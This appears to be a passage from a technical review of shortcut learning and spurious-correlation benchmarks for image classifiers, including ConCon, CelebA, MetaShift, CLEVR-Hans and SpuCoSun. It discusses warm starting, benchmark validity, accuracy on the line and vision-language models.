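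The 6-point loss in the shuffled run is about what Ash and Adams found on CIFAR-100, so ordinary warm starting could explain that part of the gap. The other 17 points must come from something about the confounded tasks, and there are at least two possibilities.

One possibility is that the network still uses the shortcut from task 1. If so, it should do best on the test images from task 1, where blue objects never mislead it. After cumulative training, the ResNet instead did worst on them, scoring 85.9%, compared with 91.0% on task 2 and 88.8% on task 3. These differences are modest compared with the variation between runs, but they are no evidence that the network kept the blue shortcut. The results fit better with the network partly using "metal and large", which works well on tasks 2 and 3 but not on task 1.

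The other possibility is that an easy first task leaves the network with poor features. Finding blue objects solves task 1 completely, so once the network can do that, there is little training signal left for learning shapes. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a simple artificial problem and shows that a spurious feature competes with the true feature and eventually suppresses it. If something similar happened in ConCon, the network would start the later stages with weak features for shape. Memorising the images that contradict its shortcuts might then be easier than learning the true rule.

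Other possible causes in the warm-starting literature include small gradients, features that change too little, and the lasting effects of small or noisy early datasets (*FIRE*, 2026). Ash and Adams found that, after warm starting, new images produced much larger gradients than images the network had already seen. This difference could matter more in ConCon, where the old shortcut fails on many images in each new task.

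### Control runs that would separate the causes

The shuffled run separates ordinary warm starting from the effect of confounded stages, but it can't show whether the confounders have to conflict with later tasks to lower accuracy. To test that, researchers could first train a ResNet to detect something easy and irrelevant, such as a yellow object, then train it on all 18,000 strict images. If its unconfounded accuracy also fell to about 73%, an easy first task would be enough to cause the drop. A score near 90% would suggest that the conflict between the shortcuts matters.

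Another useful control would reduce the influence of the old weights before each stage. Ash and Adams propose "shrink and perturb", which replaces each weight θ with

λθ + p,

where λ is between 0 and 1, and p is a small random number. In their experiments, this closed the gap while letting the network train faster than from random weights. If it raised ConCon's cumulative score to about 95%, the problem would have a cheap remedy that doesn't require anyone to identify the confounders.

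The size of the benefit may depend on the network. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) repeated the experiment with half and then all of the data. Resetting the last layer and shrink-and-perturb both worked well for VGG-16, a large image network, but improved smaller networks only slightly.

A test of any remedy should also apply it to the joint run. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 by 10.9 points with a warm start and by 10.1 points when trained from random weights. Almost all of the benefit was therefore unrelated to warm starting.

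The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is another candidate. Ash and Adams found combinations of learning rate and batch size that closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting from scratch. The final weights correlated little with the starting ones, so the network had effectively forgotten its first round. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) similarly reports that raising the effective learning rate again can restore many of the conditions that help a network learn features early in training. In cumulative training, all the old images are still available, so the only drawback of losing the old weights is the extra training time.

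Busch and colleagues say they did not tune their settings extensively, because the models found good solutions in the baseline scenarios where success was expected. But a learning rate that works from random weights may work badly from weights trained on task 1. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) supports this concern. It describes a way to continue training on CIFAR-100 as new classes arrive, producing networks that match or exceed those trained from random weights on the same data. The continued network has received more training in total, but each update takes less compute than starting again. A loss from warm starting is therefore common but not inevitable.

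Changing the order of the tasks would help as well. Blue objects are much rarer than metal or large ones, so starting with a different confounder could change the result. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026), a theoretical study of training with all earlier data, finds that learning tasks with a stronger signal first can make the later ones easier and help prevent forgetting. ConCon has six possible task orders, and Busch and colleagues report only one.

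The most direct way to check whether the cumulative network still uses the first confounder is to compare its accuracy on unconfounded scenes with and without a blue object, separately for positive and negative scenes. This needs no new training, and the generator's rules make it possible to label every such scene by whether it contains a blue, metal or large object.

### The ImageNet examples lack a shuffled run

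Busch and colleagues also tried real photographs from ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-18 on arctic foxes and jellyfish, then added broccoli and snowmobiles, and finally tiger sharks and tree frogs. Each class tends to have a typical colour. Cumulative training scored 89.3% and joint training 91.7%.

In a larger experiment, each task had four kinds of four-legged animal and four other kinds of animal or object, again grouped loosely by colour. These are the accuracies after all three tasks:

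| Training | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 76.3% | 78.5% | 84.4% |
| Joint | 83.5% | 86.3% | 86.3% |

The average gap is 5.6 points. Busch and colleagues suggest that the first task makes the network more likely to rely on colour. That is plausible, but Ash and Adams found gaps of 3.6 and 6.4 points on randomly divided photographs, where no group of images had its own confounder. Without a shuffled run for comparison, we can't rule out that the ImageNet results are due entirely to ordinary warm starting.

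They do support the paper's broader warning against treating cumulative training as an upper limit for continual learning. However, the 2019 results had already given a reason to doubt that limit, unrelated to confounders.

### A clean first stage and a confounded second

*Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (Gu and Shi, 2025) studies the same problem with different data, but reverses the usual order by introducing the shortcut only in the second stage. Gu and Shi trained a ResNet-18 on eight groups of CIFAR-100 classes, then added four new groups. Every image in two of the new groups had a small magenta square in the corner. They measured test accuracy on those two groups with the square visible and with a black square covering it.

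A network trained only on the second stage scored 62.8% with the magenta square and 60.8% without it. A network trained on both stages with DER++, an extension of DER, scored 60.1% with the square and 67.6% without it, so the square seemed to lower the second network's accuracy instead of raising it.

Gu and Shi consider their results consistent with "shortcut-induced rigidity", in which old shortcuts make it harder to learn new tasks. But the first stage had no magenta square, so the network had no such shortcut to carry over. The square also marked both groups equally, so it could not distinguish them. The experiment is more useful as a hint that a clean first stage may reduce reliance on a later confounder. Training on ConCon's unconfounded set before its three strict tasks could test this.

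*Towards Unbiased Continual Learning* (Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues, 2025) proposes selecting images for the memory buffer according to the network's confidence in them, which requires no labels for the spurious attribute. On strict ConCon, this method would face the same difficulty as BGS, because task 1 contains no counterexamples to store.

*Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (Shah et al., 2025) uses regression to estimate how the confounder affects the network's features and remove that effect, updating the estimate as new data arrive. This requires a measurement of the confounder for every training image. ConCon could provide one, but within a single task the confounder and the label match perfectly, so regression could not separate the blue object's effect on a feature from that of the sphere and the small cube.

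*Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) instead tries to keep the network's attention on meaningful parts of the image as tasks change. It reports better accuracy than earlier methods on skin photographs, where skin tone is the spurious attribute, and on ImageNet images with added noise. These tests start from a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, so the network has useful features before training on the first confounder begins. ConCon's ResNet had to learn to recognise a sphere from images it could classify without recognising one.

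## How the tests differ in difficulty and whether they agree

A ResNet-18 scored 95.7% on ConCon's unconfounded images after joint training on the strict tasks, 72.6% after cumulative training on the same images and 50.0% after joint training on the disjoint tasks. Readers therefore can't tell whether a ConCon score is good from the test's name alone, and the same is true of the other three tests.

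### The versions side by side

In this table, "shortcut only" is the score of a classifier that relies entirely on the shortcut. The last column gives the score of a similar network trained without the shortcut, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Version | Counterexamples in training | Attribute-only accuracy | Largest class | Type of score | Shortcut only | Standard training | Trained without the shortcut |
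|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, original | 73,016 | 85.1% | 85% | worst group | 0% | 47.8% | – |
| CelebA, class-balanced | 13,813 | 71.5% | 50% | worst group | 0% | 74.1% | – |
| CelebA* | 200 | 98.0% | 50% | worst group | 0% | 50.0% | – |
| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 208 | 74% | 50% | worst group | 0% | 40.6% | – |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 16 | 98% | 50% | worst group | 0% | 38.2% | – |
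| MetaShift, SubpopBench | about 700 | 69% | 57% | worst group | 0% | 82.6% | – |
| MetaShift, p = 12% | 204 | 88% | – | worst group | 0% | 71.5% | – |
| MetaShift, p = 6% | 102 | 94% | – | worst group | 0% | 70.1% | – |
| MetaShift, p = 1% | 17 | 99% | – | worst group | 0% | 56.2% | – |
| MetaShift, no counterexamples | 0 | 100% | – | worst group | 0% | 56.0% to 79.2% | – |
| MetaShift, shelves | 0 | 100% | 54% | worse of two classes | 0% | 62% to 67% | – |
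| CLEVR-Hans3 | 0 | about 74% | 33% | average | 54% | 70.3% | 97.9% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 0 | – | 14% | average | – | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| ConCon disjoint, joint | 0 | 100% | 50% | average | 50% | 50.0% | 97.0% |
| ConCon strict, joint | about 3,600 | about 80% | 50% | average | 50% | 95.7% | 97.0% |
| ConCon strict, cumulative | about 3,600 | about 80% | 50% | average | 50% | 72.6% | 97.0% |

Neither attribute-only accuracy nor the number of counterexamples ranks these tests by difficulty. Standard training does worse on the worst group of the original CelebA than on MetaShift with 17 counterexamples, even though CelebA has 73,016 counterexamples and gender alone doesn't help predict hair colour there. Nearly all of CelebA's counterexamples are non-blond women, so they don't show a network what a blond man looks like. Liang and Zou's baseline also probably upsampled MetaShift's 17 counterexamples.

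CLEVR-Hans3 shows another weakness of attribute-only accuracy. Suppose a classifier's only inputs were whether a scene contained a large grey cube and whether it contained a small metal sphere. It would be right on about 74% of the training images if the remaining objects were random, because these objects also appear by chance in the wrong classes. But the rule "a large grey cube and a large cylinder" never fails in training. Attribute-only accuracy measures how well a shortcut can replace the true rule, so it misses shortcuts that add a condition to the true rule.

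Five versions of the tests have no counterexamples, so the result depends on whether the shortcut or the true rule is easier for the network to learn. On disjoint ConCon, a network trained from random weights did no better than it would have by following the shortcut. Large pretrained networks, however, did well on MetaShift without counterexamples.

Yang and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy on their image datasets rose consistently when they pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet instead of the usual one. It rose again with SWAG, which uses a still larger and more varied collection. Pretraining with human labels usually worked better than pretraining without them.

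The position of the spurious attribute determines which remedies are possible. Cropping or masking can remove a MetaShift background, but not the signs of gender in CelebA or the colour of a CLEVR-Hans cube. In ConCon, the blue object may be the sphere itself or an irrelevant object beside it.

### Scores with different floors and ceilings

A score of 50% on ConCon means complete failure, while 50% on the worst group of CelebA* means the network is partly using hair colour, since a network using only the shortcut would score zero. Accuracy on a single class, as in the original shelf test, is even harder to interpret.

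When both the floor and the ceiling are known, a simple calculation makes scores more comparable:

(score − shortcut only) ÷ (trained without the shortcut − shortcut only).

This gives 37% for CLEVR-Hans3, 0% for disjoint ConCon, 48% for cumulative training on strict ConCon and 97% for joint training on it. It simplifies by treating reliance on a shortcut as a matter of degree, but it shows that 70.3% on CLEVR-Hans3 and 72.6% on ConCon are not similar results.

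The photographic tests lack the necessary ceiling, a measure of accuracy without the shortcut correlation. This matters because Serianni and colleagues found a worst-group accuracy of only 81% on Waterbirds even without that correlation, so about 19 points of the shortfall from 100% were not caused by the shortcut.

Even "standard training" can differ greatly between papers. Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% for it on the original CelebA, while Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) report 78.7% in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*. They tried 16 combinations of settings and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Their networks' average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, was only 83.4%, less than the 85.1% from always answering "not blond".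 On CelebA, the choice of settings can therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

A network with high worst-group accuracy can also have low precision, meaning that many of its answers for a class are wrong. Yang and colleagues found that networks with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-class precision, which is the precision for the class where it is lowest. Suppose a network recognises 160 of the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set but also labels 7% of the 7,535 non-blond men blond. It would label 687 men blond, and only 23% of those labels would be correct.

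### Shortcuts that a network learns late

Joshi and colleagues created the SpuCoSun dataset to test how the speed at which a model learns a shortcut affects how well remedies for it work. Its four classes are recreational, residential, cultural and infrastructure scenes. An image generator added sports equipment, fruit or vegetables, baked goods or a container to each picture, so the background is the correct clue and the object is the shortcut. Each class was paired with one kind of object, which appeared in 98.5% of its training images.

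The sports equipment was always a golf ball in the "fast" version, but could be a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball in the "slow" version, which takes a network longer to learn. The other objects varied in the same way, and the rest of each picture was identical in both versions. The networks still learned the object before the scene in both.

| Method | Source of the groups | Worst group, slow shortcut | Worst group, fast shortcut |
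|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 29.3% | 21.9% |
| JTT | inferred | 55.8% | 63.5% |
| SPARE | inferred | 62.2% | 66.3% |
| EIIL | inferred | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| Group balancing | true labels | 69.9% | 64.4% |
| Group DRO | true labels | 65.5% | 64.7% |
| PDE | true labels | 67.6% | 66.0% |

The slower shortcut harmed standard training less but was harder to correct without group labels. JTT, SPARE and EIIL infer the groups from how a network with standard training behaves. They work best if that network relies almost entirely on the shortcut at first, because its early answers then separate the majority from the minority images. With the slower shortcut, the network also used some of the scene early on, and the methods assigned more minority images to the majority groups.

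On average, the three inference methods scored 0.3 points lower than the three methods with true labels on the fast version and 6.4 points lower on the slow version. The paper's conclusion that inference methods struggle with slow shortcuts fits JTT and SPARE better than EIIL, which scored slightly higher with the slow shortcut than with the fast one, and about the same as group DRO.

A theoretical result is consistent with the scores for standard training. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) shows that when the spurious feature has a smaller magnitude in the input, the minority group has to be smaller for the same failure to occur. These results may help explain why the metal sphere, whose material is hard to see, caused so little trouble in CLEVR-Hans3. A direct test of this explanation would measure how early a network can predict each confounder.

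### More groups and more classes

Joshi and colleagues also compared five datasets of increasing complexity. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy, averaged over the methods, was at most 5 points on the datasets with four groups (Waterbirds and CelebA), nearly 10 points with eight groups and 18 points with 16. On each dataset with more than four groups, even the best method left a gap of 7.9 to 10.1 points.

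One explanation is that no single choice of settings suits many small groups at once. Group DRO has the added problem that its group weights keep changing. On SpuCoSun, it gave very different weights to minority groups of the same size. Giving every group the same weight worked better on four of the five datasets, but not on CelebA.

Taking a minimum over more groups biases the result downward, which may explain some of the trend. The datasets also differ in correlation strength and pretraining. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a controlled experiment is impossible, because changing the number of groups or classes always changes something else.

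The evidence on the number of classes is also mixed. In two datasets with eight groups each, worst-group and average accuracy were almost unrelated across methods when there were two classes, but strongly negatively related when there were four. In CLEVR-Hans7, the extra classes seem to have weakened a shortcut, so the content of added classes may matter more than their number.

### Four types of shift

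Yang and colleagues offer a more systematic way to describe these differences. They divide an image into core features x_core, which determine the label y, and an attribute a. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | x_core, a) = [P(x_core | y) ÷ P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) ÷ P(a | x_core)] × P(y).

The first factor describes the intended clue, so it should stay the same between training and test. A classifier can go wrong if the other two factors change. Yang and colleagues distinguish four cases:

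- Spurious correlation: an attribute is much more common with one label in training than at test time.
- Attribute imbalance: some attribute values are much rarer than others in training.
- Class imbalance: some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- Attribute generalisation: an attribute value appears at test time but not in training.

They assign spurious correlation and class imbalance to CelebA, and only spurious correlation to MetaShift. To find out what helps in each case, they balanced the data while training either the feature extractor or the last layer. These are the changes in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the datasets dominated by each type:

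| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

CelebA combines the two types that respond best to balancing the last layer, so it favours methods that do this. Without group labels, the best method on CelebA beat standard training by 16.5 points. On MetaShift the largest gain was 3.0 points, and only 10 of the 16 alternatives beat standard training.

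The shelf test is a test of attribute generalisation as well as spurious correlation. So are CLEVR-Hans and disjoint ConCon, because their test scenes combine labels and attributes that never occur together in training. None of the methods in Yang and colleagues' study made much progress on attribute generalisation, so a high rank on CelebA is weak evidence that a method will succeed on the rendered tests.

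The strength of a correlation doesn't determine its effect either. Yang and colleagues measure it by normalised mutual information,

2 I(A; Y) ÷ [H(A) + H(Y)],

where I(A; Y) is the information that attribute and label share, and H is the entropy of each. The result is 0 for unrelated variables and 1 for a perfect match. Applied to the group sizes, this formula gives about 0.11 for CelebA and 0.13 for the SubpopBench version of MetaShift. By this measure the shortcut is slightly stronger in MetaShift, yet standard training does far better there.

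### Do the benchmarks rank methods alike?

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Samuel Bell, Diane Bouchacourt and Levent Sagun compared worst-group accuracies from SubpopBench and found only a mild correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA. The correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of everyday objects in different settings, was negative. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

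In Yang and colleagues' comparison without group labels, the scores of 17 methods on CelebA and MetaShift have a correlation of 0.42. With only 17 methods, two unrelated benchmarks would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in ten. Much of the correlation comes from LfF, which did badly on both datasets. Without LfF it is 0.25, and also removing LISA, which has the same scores as Mixup in this comparison, lowers it to 0.16. A good result on one of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well on the other.

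The contrast between Waterbirds and NICO++ is less stable than it appears. Without group labels, last-layer retraining was the best method on both, with 89.0% and 38.0%. In Bell and colleagues' own experiments, LISA was the best on Waterbirds. NICO++ scores are also very noisy. With 60 classes and six settings, its 17,483 test images are split among as many as 360 groups. Two methods scored exactly 33.3% in all three runs and another exactly 25.0%, which suggests that the worst group had only a few images.

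Repeating an experiment on one dataset can also change the results considerably. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on MetaShift was 85.6% with group labels in Yang and colleagues' study and 75.9% in Bell and colleagues'. The difference amounts to about six photographs. So benchmarks would still disagree somewhat even if they measured the same ability.

### Three requirements for a valid benchmark

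Bell and colleagues propose that a useful benchmark should meet three requirements:

- Standard training should have clearly different accuracies on different groups.
- Different methods should have different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark should agree with others that are similarly difficult because of a spurious correlation, and disagree with those that aren't.

Checking the third requirement needs a measure of difficulty. They train one network normally and another with the loss on each image weighted by the inverse of its group's size. They then compare how well the two networks predict the labels of the worst group:

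K = log [P(labels | images, reweighted network) ÷ P(labels | images, standard network)].

A high K means that reweighting helps a lot. This measure was checked by varying the correlation in CelebA and Waterbirds, and K rose as the correlation became stronger. On Waterbirds, K fell when noise was added to the backgrounds, which made the shortcut harder to use.

For each benchmark, they plotted its correlation with every other benchmark against the difference in K. The "agreement slope" in the next table measures how quickly agreement falls as that difference grows, so higher is better. The middle columns are standard deviations in percentage points.

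| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| Animals and plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| ImageNet backgrounds | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that CelebA, Waterbirds and MetaShift meet all the requirements. The animals-and-plants test and MultiNLI, a language benchmark, fail only the third, and the ImageNet backgrounds test meets none.

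MetaShift's pass is doubtful. Its K is lower than that of the animals-and-plants test, which Bell and colleagues designed to have no usable shortcut. The spurious attribute in that test is whether a photograph comes from Asia or Europe, which a simple classifier couldn't tell. The methods' scores on MetaShift also have a standard deviation of only 2.95 points, while the sampling error of a single score is more than four points. Bell and colleagues set no numerical threshold for passing. These results are for the mild SubpopBench version and might be very different with 17 counterexamples.

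CelebA's high K probably reflects class imbalance as well as the gender shortcut. Reweighting by group size also gives the two classes equal weight, so K would probably be positive even if blond hair were rare but unrelated to gender. Comparing the reweighted network with one trained on balanced classes would better isolate the effect of gender.

Bell and colleagues also object to CelebA's labels, which reduce gender to two categories chosen by annotators. They argue that this could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people, and they say researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark. This is a reason to prefer another dataset even if CelebA's scores are informative.

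### Choosing the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues recommend that someone with a new dataset calculate its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best on that benchmark. They tested this by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one, and compared it with choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks or over only the valid ones.

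| New dataset | Best on all benchmarks | Best on valid benchmarks | Best on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |

Choosing by the closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, including one tie. Most of the gains were small, but the loss on MetaShift was large. Averaged over all eight datasets, this approach scored 0.5 points less than choosing by the valid benchmarks. MetaShift had no close match, since its nearest valid benchmark was a set of coloured digits with a K of 0.80.

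Calculating K also requires group labels and two trained networks. Anyone who has those could try several methods directly on the new data, if the validation set contains enough rare images to choose between the methods. Bell and colleagues found that group DRO, resampling, reweighting and a method that retrains the last layer on balanced data all did consistently well across benchmarks, and this simpler finding may be more useful.

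### Different shifts should produce different rankings

Averaging over benchmarks makes sense only if they measure the same thing. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates diversity shift, in which the training and test data come from visibly different sources, from correlation shift, in which the link between a feature and the label changes. Correlation shift occurs, for example, when digits are coloured red or green and the link between colour and label reverses at test time.

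CelebA and the indoor and outdoor MetaShift test are examples of correlation shift. The shelf test adds diversity shift, because its background is new. A method that balances groups could therefore do well on CelebA and badly on the shelf test without either result being wrong. ConCon's cumulative training adds the order of the data as a factor, which neither category covers.

*Spawrious*, a benchmark of generated pictures, includes shortcuts that link groups of classes to groups of backgrounds, as well as the usual kind that links each class to one background. It also criticises earlier benchmarks as over-saturated, meaning that many methods already score close to the maximum. CelebA has a similar problem, since several methods score near 90% and there are only 180 blond men to compare them on.

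Differences in how methods rank would be more worrying between two tests with the same type of shift, similar class sizes and similar numbers of counterexamples. Such differences are currently hard to distinguish from noise because the test groups are small.

### Averages that hide failures

On many image benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on new data too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. This makes shortcuts seem hardly to matter, but Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that the pattern can hide large sets of images on which the models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse.

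OODSelect is an algorithm that searches for a subset of test images, of a chosen size, on which the correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is as low as possible. Its developers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test images each one classified correctly. They used one set of models to select the subset and others to check the correlation.

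In a test on chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. For wildlife photographs from a new camera location, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on about 16% of the images. On PACS, which tests classifiers on sketches after training them on other styles of picture, only about 6% of the images formed a subset with a clearly negative correlation.

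Searching for a negative correlation makes finding one more likely, so the controls matter. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the correlation was near zero on the images misclassified most often. The negative correlation also appeared, though more weakly, when the models used for selection and checking had different architectures. But a negative correlation doesn't prove a shortcut is responsible. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can also produce one. Wrong test labels could have a similar effect, since a better model would disagree with them more often.

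On CelebA, standard training can beat group DRO in average accuracy while doing far worse on blond men. Group scores reveal this failure only because the dataset includes gender labels. The average for all blond men could still hide a weakness on those with beards.

### Does the test remove the shortcut?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, call a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test resistance to shortcuts but its test data don't penalise their use. They derive the conditions under which a change in the data reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked had accuracy on the line.

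An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that the main condition is for the spurious correlation to reverse or weaken sufficiently at test time. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that detects collapsed lungs by looking for the chest tube used to treat them. If nearly all the test patients with a collapsed lung also had a tube, the model would score well and the test would not reveal its reliance on the tube.

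The four benchmarks meet this condition to different degrees:

| Test | Link between shortcut and label at test time | Does the score penalise the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, original | unchanged | on the worst group, but not on average |
| CelebA* | removed | yes |
| MetaShift, SubpopBench | apparently similar to training | on the worst group, but not on average |
| MetaShift, p = 12%, 6% or 1% | removed | yes |
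| MetaShift, no counterexamples | reversed | yes |
| MetaShift, shelves | removed, with a new background | yes, but the new background may also lower it |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | removed for two of the three classes | yes, but the third class dilutes the effect |
| ConCon, unconfounded | removed | yes |

The original CelebA test set is a valid shortcut test if results are reported as worst-group accuracy, because the rule "men are not blond" is wrong for every blond man, whatever share of the test set blond men make up. A paper that reported only average accuracy on the same photographs would be using a misspecified benchmark.

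On the SubpopBench version of MetaShift, models that do well on average usually also do well on the worst group, which is closer to accuracy on the line. Results on CLEVR-Hans3 hint at the opposite pattern, since Stammer and colleagues' convolutional network did better than Turan and colleagues' linear classifier on the validation set but much worse on the test set. Checking this properly would require many more models trained on the same images.

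Stanford HAI lists three recommendations from the misspecification research: researchers should prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, avoid averaging over datasets, and reconsider how they select models when the evaluation doesn't match the intended use. Noisy data can also break accuracy on the line, so the absence of that pattern doesn't by itself show that a benchmark tests for shortcuts.

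### Vision-language models

Large vision-language models learn from huge numbers of images paired with text, and can classify an image from a written description of the classes without any training on the benchmark. Salaudeen and colleagues tested such models on the subsets where conventional models with higher accuracy on the familiar data had done worse. Vision-language models that were more accurate on the familiar data tended to be more accurate on these subsets too, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00.

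They warn against interpreting this as resistance to shortcuts. The vision-language models were not trained on the "familiar" images during the experiment either, so both sets may have been equally new to them. Or both may have been in the models' original training data, because many of these datasets are public. The experiment also included none of the four benchmarks discussed here.

A direct test on CelebA would have the same problem. A model that had never seen CelebA's training set could not have learned a shortcut from it, though it might have learned a similar link between gender and blond hair elsewhere. A high score would show that it recognises hair colour well, but not how it would respond to biased training data.

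Results with additional training are more informative. Joshi and colleagues used standard training on SpuCoSun for a ResNet-50 pretrained with CLIP, and its worst-group accuracy was still below 30%. On CelebA*, a new last layer trained on fixed CLIP features classified only half of the worst group correctly. Pretraining on captions therefore doesn't prevent a network from picking up a strong shortcut afterwards. Both results come from CLIP's image network, which is much older and smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

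Qwen-7B, a complete vision-language model, did almost as badly on the CLEVR-Hans3 validation set as on the test set, so the confounders can explain few of its errors.

Researchers could test a current model by showing it confounded training scenes as examples and having it classify unconfounded ones, then repeating the test with unconfounded examples. CLEVR-Hans and ConCon suit this best because their generators can produce new scenes that the model could not have seen during pretraining.
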